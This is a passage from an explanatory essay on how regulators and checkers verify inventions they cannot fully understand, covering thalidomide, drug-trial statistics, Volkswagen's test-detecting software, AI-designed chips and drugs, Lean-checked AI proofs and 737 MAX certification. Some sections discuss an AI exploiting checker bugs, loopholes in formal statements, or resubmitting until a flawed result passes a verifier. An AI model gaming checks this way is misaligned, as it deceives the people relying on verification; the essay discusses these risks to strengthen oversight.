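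Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. It would not run another study but offered a warning label. Its representative, Joseph Murray, argued that so many people had taken the drug that any problem would already have been noticed. On 30 November 1961 he told the FDA that the German maker was withdrawing it because of a possible link to birth defects, including missing and shortened limbs. Companies had sold thalidomide in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*. It harmed about 10,000 children, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

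Kelsey said the news surprised her. She had not predicted missing limbs and had objected only that there was "no evidence that it was safe". That was enough to hold up the application, because the law put the burden of proof on Merrell. But she succeeded partly because the application was poor. A competent trial in adults with insomnia might well have satisfied the FDA, since the nerve damage took months to appear and the drug seemed almost harmless in animals. By insisting on evidence, Kelsey gained a year, during which doctors in other countries discovered the danger in their own patients.

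The protection was also incomplete. Merrell had already given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors as a trial drug, and told some of them not to bother much about keeping records. The FDA later linked ten cases of limb defects to those supplies and at least seven to thalidomide obtained abroad.

### What a clean trial still allows

Murray's argument, that nobody had seen any harm, sounds stronger than it is. If a drug harms a proportion r of its users, the chance that a trial of n patients contains no victim is (1 − r)^n, as in the modafinil example. The highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean trial is the one that makes this chance 5%:

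(1 − r)^n = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million users would include about 1,000 people harmed. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited this rule to the statistician James Hanley and applied it to their fellow surgeons' published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged major blood vessel. By this rule, the upper limit on the true risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. They thought it was premature or even irresponsible to call such an operation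 "the method of choice" on the strength of one series.

The rule gives only an upper limit on the rate of a harm, and when a trial finds no cases, the true rate may well be zero. Lowering that limit is expensive because it takes a larger trial. To rule out a harm that affects one user in 10,000, a company would need to test 30,000 patients without a single case.

The n in the formula should also include only people who could suffer the harm. A trial of thalidomide in 3,000 men would have had an n of zero for birth defects. The rule doesn't help with harms that are common without the drug. If 1% of patients would have had a heart attack anyway, only a comparison with patients not taking the drug can show whether it caused more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that risk, researchers need about 2,300 patients in each group.

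### Products that can recognise the test

The 3/n rule assumes that the product behaves in the test as it will in use. Volkswagen deliberately built diesel cars that did not. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.

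Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments and the roads did not explain the high readings from the other two.

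Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year and carried out a recall that made little difference. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to certify its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The West Virginia researchers did not know about the software when they started and had not read any of its code. They exposed a cheat on one black-box test by running another under conditions the maker could not predict. Regulators had good reason to prefer laboratory tests, because hills, traffic and weather make every road test different, and a company can fairly object to a limit that depends on traffic. Regulators can still use laboratory tests to compare cars and varied road tests to check whether the laboratory results hold on the road.

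### When the test measures a substitute

Sometimes the property that matters takes years to measure, so an institution accepts a substitute that can be measured sooner. Drug regulators call this a surrogate endpoint. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how this can go wrong. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large, identically designed trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis predicted they would fail.

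Fuller data then showed that the two trials had different results. In one, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other, they did very slightly worse than the placebo group. The drug had cleared amyloid in both. In November 2020, none of the FDA's 11 outside advisers voted that the evidence showed the drug was effective. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, reasoning that removing amyloid was "reasonably likely" to help patients. About 41% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling or small bleeds on their scans, compared with 10% on placebo, though most of those affected had no symptoms. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 before finishing a further trial that might have settled whether it worked.

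A test that relies on a surrogate is not a pure black-box test. Whether clearing amyloid helps a patient depends on what amyloid does in the disease, so the FDA was relying on a disputed theory of mechanism. The theory later gained some support when lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27%, or 0.45 points on the same scale. But that result came after the FDA's decision, and the benefit was small. People can measure a surrogate very accurately and still learn little about whether patients will notice any difference.

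### Chips and medicines designed by AI

Black-box tests suit some AI-generated inventions well. In December 2024 Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton, and his colleagues published an AI method for designing parts of wireless chips. Human designers usually start from familiar shapes and adjust them. The AI system starts from the behaviour the designer wants and takes minutes to search for a pattern of metal that would produce it. The patterns look random, and Sengupta said that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

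Engineers can check a chip design even if nobody can explain why its particular pattern of metal works. The physics of how metal guides radio waves is well known, so they can test the design in an independent simulator before they build it. They can then send signals through the finished chip at every frequency it will handle and measure what comes out. They can repeat this on a thousand copies in the heat and the cold, whereas drug regulators cannot test patients in any comparable way.

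Tests have to cover the conditions in which an invention will be used. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to configure a chip that could tell two tones apart. The chip worked, although some parts of the circuit it needed had no visible connection to the output. It was reliable only over a range of about 10°C, roughly the range it was exposed to while evolving. A tester who tried it only at room temperature would have passed it. Engineers habitually design circuits to tolerate changes in temperature, but simulated evolution does so only if someone includes temperature in the score used to select designs.

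Medicines are much harder to test. Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company used AI both to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In a phase 2a trial published in June 2025, researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 ml more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 ml less.

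That result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The 95% confidence intervals were 11 to 186 ml for the drug and −116 to 76 ml for placebo. These imply an interval of roughly −11 to 248 ml for the 119 ml difference, so chance could explain it. The trial mainly tested safety, but it was small for that too. If a particular harm struck none of the 18 patients on the highest dose, its true rate could still be about 15%. Lung volume is also a partial substitute for what patients care about, breathing comfortably and staying alive, although regulators have accepted it for earlier drugs for this disease.

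A phase 3 trial of rentosertib that began in 2026 can resolve much of this without anyone examining the AI. Zasocitinib, which is closer to approval, has succeeded in two phase 3 trials for psoriasis.

### One pivotal trial or two

A pivotal trial is a large, late trial on which a drug's approval mainly rests. For decades the FDA normally expected two. In February 2026 its commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biologics, announced that the new default would be one, plus confirming evidence from other sources. The law had allowed this since 1997, and it was already common. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had a single pivotal trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one.

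*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) itself explains the statistical basis for the old two-trial rule. By the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help in one trial, so 250 of every 10,000 useless drugs would pass. The chance of passing two trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000.

How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs that companies test are useless. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach their final trials, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time:

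| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One | 450 | 12 or 13 |
| 500 | Two | 405 | Fewer than 1 |
| 100 | One | 90 | 22 or 23 |
| 100 | Two | 81 | Fewer than 1 |

With one trial, about 3% of approved drugs would be useless in the first case and 20% in the second. Adding a second trial nearly eliminates these false approvals, but it also rejects a tenth of the working drugs that passed the first trial.

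Prasad and Makary argue, in effect, that modern drug development looks more like the first case. Companies now know much more about their drugs' biology before a large trial begins, and regulators can check whether a drug hits its target and changes the markers it should. A pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. They also argue that one good trial is better than two bad ones, because a poor comparison drug or a dubious outcome measure will mislead no matter how many times a company repeats the trial. Reviewers with only one trial to examine could look more closely at its design.

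They are right about bad trials, but their confidence in biology is harder to share because most drugs that enter phase 3 still go no further. Aducanumab is a difficult case for both sides. If Biogen had run only the more favourable of its two trials, it would have reported a statistically significant benefit. But lecanemab's later success suggests that the less favourable trial may have been misleading.

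A second trial also protects against accidents. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* gives the example of a 4% chance that a supply or conduct failure ruins a trial's data. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both trials is 0.16%, so a company that relies on one trial is 25 times as likely to end up with no sound trial. Dropping the second trial also reduces the safety evidence. If it would have been as large as the first, dropping it halves the number of patients and doubles the highest rate of harm that is consistent with seeing no cases.

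Makary and Prasad's critics objected to the process as much as the statistics. According to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and called it "very dangerous" to change the review process through a two-page editorial. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly run the FDA's drug centre, said the policy was one of his reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the approach reasonable but wanted more detail. He said some of the large heart trials he had worked on had each essentially met the statistical standard of two trials.

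Califf's point suggests a sensible compromise of accepting one trial but demanding a much stronger result from it. Since 2001, the European Medicines Agency has accepted a single trial only if it is "exceptionally compelling", with evidence considerably stronger than the usual 5% threshold. This protects against a lucky result, but not against a flaw that runs through the whole trial. In September 2026 the agency's leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default.

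The American policy has continued although Makary and Prasad, who wrote it, have both left the FDA. Makary resigned on 12 May 2026, and Turow (2026), in *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, thought the agency might return to requiring two trials in most cases. Instead, on 24 June the FDA issued a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which widened the circumstances in which one trial would be enough. The comment period closed in September, and the draft is not binding.

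Under the draft, the FDA would consider early trials that support a drug's mechanism and dose as confirming evidence alongside the results of a single trial, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*. Prasad and Makary also said that the agency might still ask for a second trial if a drug's mechanism was vague or nonspecific. Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug, has a known target and could benefit from the new default of one trial. A company whose AI finds a useful molecule that nobody can explain would have less evidence to support its single trial, and should plan to run a second.

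## Checking a proof instead of understanding it

A mathematical proof covers every case included in its statement, whereas a trial or laboratory test covers only the cases someone tries. A computer can check a proof even if no person has understood it. A gatekeeper with such a proof does not have to understand the invention or wait to see how it behaves. But the method works only for claims that someone can state precisely, which excludes much of what people want to know about a drug or a chip.

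### Why some answers are easier to check than to find

Suppose someone wants to split 8,051 into two smaller factors. If they try the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), they will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Anyone else can then check the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication.

The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them widens quickly as the numbers grow. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1, which has 21 digits, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Trying the primes in order would have taken him more than ten million divisions. He used better methods and still reportedly needed "three years of Sundays". His audience could check the result with one long multiplication, without knowing how he had found the factors or whether he was honest.

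Cole's factors are a certificate, meaning evidence supplied with a claim that lets someone check the claim mechanically. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. "Does this number have a factor below a given limit, other than 1?" belongs to NP, because the factor itself is the certificate. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions outside P, which would mean that some answers are harder to find than to check.

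The definition covers only "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows of a short certificate that would always prove that a very large sudoku has none. This matters to gatekeepers because they often want to know that an invention has no hidden danger.

Not every task is easier to check than to do. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people takes years, far longer than proposing it. Preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for marking an exam. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check, because developers can train a system on anything they can score. AI has so far advanced much further in mathematics than in medicine, which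 fits this prediction.

### One counterexample and nine mathematicians

The Jacobian conjecture held that whenever a polynomial map changes area or volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it. A polynomial map is built from formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) never changes the area of a shape, and the map that turns (u, v) into (u − v², v) undoes it.

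By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Someone can check the counterexample by working out the volume factor, confirming that it is constant, and showing that two different starting points land in the same place, which means no other map can undo the original one. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

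The unit-distance problem had no such shortcut. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. Disproving a claim about growth requires a family of arrangements with ever more points, not just one drawing, and an argument that counts the pairs in all of them. An internal OpenAI model produced a disproof in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified it.

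Unlike a mechanical check, expert readers can notice whether an argument answers the question Erdős asked and pick up ideas to use elsewhere. But their time is scarce. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers together in October. Giving each paper nine readers would take about 6,500 readings.

Readers also miss errors, and sometimes they cannot check every step. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before another mathematician found the gap. Referees spent about four years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. They reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. Hales and a team then spent more than a decade producing a version that a computer could check in full.

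### How a proof assistant works

Hales's second version was a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines this as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People write and check formal proofs with software called a proof assistant. Lean, the one behind the AI proofs of 2026, works in three steps:

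1. A person or an AI writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, using definitions from a library.
2. A person or an AI writes a formal proof, which Lean breaks down into steps that each follow from a rule of logic.
3. A small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof.

Lean's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so readers need not trust the author, and only the kernel has to be correct. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but Lean can list, on request, every unproved assumption a theorem depends on. A finished proof should depend on no more than three standard axioms.

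Checking a proof can still take a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. Xena reports that the mathematician Anthropic asked to look at it ran out of memory on his own machine and told the company he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code run. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A checker who has to borrow the maker's computer is not fully independent, though this problem is cheap to fix.

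### Whether to trust the checker

In July 2026 Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, because of a bug in its kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), reports that the developers posted a fix one hour after the bug report.

Lean's users guard against such bugs by running a proof through several checkers written by different people. In this case one of them, nanoda, also accepted the false proof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that also turns out to be broken. De Moura answers that the copy of nanoda was a week out of date, and that the false proof needed two unrelated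 bugs to pass both programs. That is a fair defence of using several checkers, but a gatekeeper would have to keep them all up to date to get the benefit.

A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker itself works. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it will never accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory contains none. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. A few weeks later, mathematicians used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and people can run the Riemann proof through other checkers too. These checks guard against circularity, since Claude had also found the Riemann proof.

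The proof about con-leche does not cover the compiler, the program that turns its code into something a machine can run. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same method. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it affected both compilers.

Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Still, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. It recommends that someone trustworthy first write the statement in a separate file. A tool then checks that the submitted proof is of exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms, and that several kernels accept it.

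### Whether the theorem says what people meant

No kernel can tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n.

This is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would meet the conditions, and Lean would accept a short proof of a worthless theorem.

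A reader therefore has to check the statement and every definition it relies on, but can skip the definitions that appear only inside the proof. OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture shows how much work this can save. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space with the same basic shape as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it, meaning that some map between them is smooth in both directions. To refute it, OpenAI's model had to show that no such map exists between one particular space and the sphere, which, unlike the Jacobian counterexample, cannot be confirmed by a short calculation. GeekRadar explains that mathematicians handle such problems with an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two equivalent spaces, so two spaces with different values cannot be equivalent.

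*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counted 327,902 lines of Lean code in the release. Its scan found no added axioms in the proof and no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The theorem's statement takes only a few lines and is adapted from Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose definitions human experts check. The auditors also plan to go through the definitions inside the proof, which would help people understand the result but isn't needed to know whether the conjecture is false.

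The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to read. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the theorem, each of them belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

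The agents' work exposed errors that human readers had missed for decades. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or forgotten conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious error was in the published proof of a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the proof was wrong, although the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves the theorem in a different way. So the mathematicians who believed the classification were right, even though one of their written arguments for it did not work.

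Here the statement is long because it has to define all 26 exceptions. According to Xena, it relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the blog's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the ones for the exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved. This is good evidence against definitions that leave out a real group, but not against definitions that let in too many. Those would make the theorem easier to prove, and probably only a person reading the definitions would notice.

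A Lean proof can also prove something other than the main result of the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on fluid motion does not correspond to the written one. It also proves that no algorithm can reliably translate ambiguous mathematical prose into Lean while preserving its meaning. A gatekeeper doesn't usually need such a translation. If the formal statement is right and Lean accepts its proof, the theorem is true, whatever mistakes the written version contains. But anyone who learns the argument from the written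 version, or builds on one of its intermediate steps, is relying on something Lean has not checked.

### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that people draw the wrong lesson from NP. Computer scientists define NP as a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking a solution is easier than finding one within that class. People can't infer anything from this about problems outside it.

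His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Producing such a program is trivial, since one that prints "hello" and stops will do. But checking one can be impossible, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program halts.

One commenter replied that Wentworth was comparing the easiest program to write with the hardest one to check. Suppose a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one. In the same way, someone who wants a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Another commenter said that no method can work out in every case whether a program does its job, but that it is easy to check a supplied proof that it does.

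If someone says only that a very large number, such as Cole's, is the product of two primes, checking the claim may be hopeless. Checking is easy if they also supply the two primes, and the checker can refuse to consider any claim that comes without them.

These replies are right about a gatekeeper that can set its own terms, and Frances Kelsey did much the same when she kept sending back Merrell's thalidomide application. But refusing every unclear case also rejects some good inventions. It works well when the maker can easily produce a clearer version, as a programmer often can. A chemist usually can't redesign a molecule to make its safety obvious, because no one can judge that from a written description.

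Wentworth answered that everyday experience misleads people because most of it does not involve an adversary. Reviewers of scientific papers can be useful even if they miss many errors. Someone who wants to hide a flaw needs only one place to put it, so the checker has to look everywhere. The maker may also search for flaws that this particular checker will miss.

Allowing repeated submissions can make it more likely that a bad one is accepted. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad submissions and a maker submits 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An honest maker runs the same risk when using an AI system to generate candidates until one passes.

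The commenter who gave the sand example also replied that a hidden flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. That is a good reason to pay people, or other AI systems, to look for flaws. But finding and fixing ten flaws does not prove to the gatekeeper that there is no eleventh.

Wentworth is right that checking is not always easier, but people can often make it easier, as his critics point out. The Lean procedure is the best example. The maker has to supply a certificate for a statement the outsider controls, and persuasive arguments don't help. An adversary can still look for a bug in the checker or a loophole in the statement, but these offer far fewer ways to cheat than a human reviewer's judgment does.

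### Why inventions rarely come with a complete specification

To use this method on an invention, someone has to write a specification, a precise statement of what the invention must and must not do. Writing one is often about as hard as designing the invention, and it takes expertise, because an outsider may not know which requirements to include.

Parts of a chip are easy to specify. A published standard defines exactly what a processor should return when it divides one number by another. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium got some divisions wrong, and the recall cost the company $475 million. Chip makers have since used formal proofs to check circuits of this kind. But in 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that can extract passwords and other secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to perform certain operations. The affected chips gave the right answers,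 but their specifications did not cover what the timing might reveal, so a proof that a chip met its specification would not have exposed the problem.

A drug's specification would have to define how much nausea is acceptable for a given amount of relief, and for which patients. Even if everyone agreed on a specification, nobody has a model of the human body exact enough to prove that a molecule will meet it.

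A policy is even harder to check, because people disagree about what it should achieve and change their behaviour in response to it, as California's electricity traders did.

Proof is most useful today in software, because a program is itself a precise object to reason about. According to Lean (2026), a presentation from the Lean language's developers, Microsoft engineers are using Lean to verify SymCrypt, an encryption library, and one of them said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." A team at Google is working on sections of code in the language Rust where the compiler cannot guarantee that memory is used safely. Such sections account for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. Engineers can also prove that a program never divides by zero, that two versions of it always give the same output, or that a checker such as con-leche never accepts a contradiction.

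Independent testing suggests that such proofs are worth having. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported feeding millions of randomly generated programs to C compilers and finding bugs in every one they tried. One of these compilers, CompCert, has a formal proof for most of its design. The researchers found errors only in the parts the proof did not cover, despite spending about six years of processor time looking.

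A gatekeeper could ask the maker of an AI-designed processor for a proof that its arithmetic is correct, and reject the design if the maker can't provide one. The gatekeeper would still have to measure the finished chip's heat, radio interference and lifespan in a laboratory.

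## Reviewing the maker's evidence and inspecting its product

No test programme can cover every flight an airliner will make, and nobody can write a complete specification for the aircraft. Aviation regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence the manufacturer assembled, including drawings, calculations, flight-test results and analyses of what would happen if each part failed. Regulators of oil platforms, railways and nuclear plants work in much the same way. They read the maker's file, question it and check parts of it themselves. Occasionally a gatekeeper also goes into the company to examine the product.

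### How reviewers read a safety case

A safety case is a developer's structured written argument, with evidence, that its product is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after Piper Alpha exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, wanted operators to work out the dangers of their own platforms instead of checking their compliance with rules others had written.

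The argument starts from a main claim, for example that everyone on a platform could escape a fire. The operator splits this into smaller claims, perhaps that the fire walls would hold for an hour and that the whole crew could reach the lifeboats in half that time. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as a furnace test or a timed drill.

A reviewer first checks that the case describes the platform as it is now, since operators often modify their equipment. The reviewer then asks whether the smaller claims, if all true, would be enough to establish the main one. They wouldn't be enough if, for example, smoke could fill the only route to the lifeboats. Next, the reviewer picks some of the claims and traces them back to the raw evidence. Finally, the reviewer looks for dangers that the case never mentions, which is the hardest part because nothing in the file indicates them. The reviewer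 needs to know a lot about fires and platforms to do all this, but doesn't need to be able to design a platform.

Long arguments can be weaker than they look. If the main claim needs ten smaller claims to be true, and each is independently 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Makers add backups so that the main claim can still hold if one smaller claim is false, but a backup is much less useful if the same event can disable both it and the system it backs up. For example, a fire that burns through a power cable might stop both the alarm and the sprinkler pumps.

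A certification file is less open-ended, because the regulator has written the rules and the maker has to show that its product complies with each one. In the United States, an aircraft maker and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree at the start which rules apply and how the maker will show compliance, such as by flight test, calculation or inspection. The maker then produces the evidence, and someone acting for the FAA accepts or rejects it.

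The file includes safety assessments, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail and classify each failure by its worst likely effect. A "major" failure should happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one less than once in ten million, and a "catastrophic" one less than once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophe. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, these limits would allow a particular major failure up to 30 times a year, but a particular catastrophic one only about once in 330 years. The maker proposes the classification, which largely determines how many backups a system needs and how closely anyone examines it.

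### How delegated certification works

The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every page of an airliner's file. Under a system called delegated certification, the maker's own employees carry out some of the checks. The company pays them, but they act for the FAA when they approve a test plan or an analysis. The FAA chooses which items to keep for its own staff. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

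Besides lowering costs, delegation relies on the maker's engineers, who know the design and may notice a fault that a visiting official would miss. It also lets the FAA save its own experts for whatever is new or dangerous. But the FAA learns what is new or dangerous mostly from the maker. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement at the time of the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. A separate weakness is that the Boeing employees could come under pressure from their managers.

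### How the FAA came to approve MCAS

The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). When a company changes an approved aircraft, US rules let it leave the unaffected parts out of the new assessment. Boeing fitted the MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward, which made the nose rise too readily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

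MCAS was originally for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make. Then flight tests showed that the nose also rose too readily at low speed, and in 2016 Boeing extended the software to deal with that:

| Feature of MCAS | Early design | Design as certified |
|---|---|---|
| When it could act | At high speed | At high and low speed |
| What triggered it | A steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force | A steep angle to the airflow |
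| Furthest it could tilt the stabilizer at once | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Sensors it used to measure the angle | One | One |

Without the g-force condition, one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS in ordinary flight. If the pilots used their switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and then tilted the stabilizer again if the sensor still showed a steep angle. Two full activations in a row could move the stabilizer most or all of the way to its limit.

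The US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that Boeing had presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system that would act only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers gave it little attention. Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents detailing the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.

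In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked those training officials to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. They agreed. Forkner's colleagues may not have told him about the redesign by then, so the account he gave the officials may have been sincere but outdated. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

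Meanwhile, the FAA increased the share of certification plans it delegated to Boeing, from 28 of 87 originally to 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing's employees also approved the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", and a system in that class may depend on a single sensor. The classification assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would have caused the movement. In a real aircraft, that failure also shook the control column and produced false warnings about speed and altitude. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS would have to find the fault amid all this. Boeing already had some evidence against its assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and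 Infrastructure describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic".

The FAA certified the first MAX on 8 March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa less than five months later. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both, MCAS acted repeatedly on false readings from one sensor while the pilots struggled to raise the nose.

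### What the international review found

The FAA asked experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, along with some of its own staff who had not worked on the MAX, to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. They spent two intensive weeks on compliance documents that Boeing held. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had inadequate awareness of MCAS and only limited involvement in certifying it, so it could not independently judge whether the work Boeing proposed was adequate.

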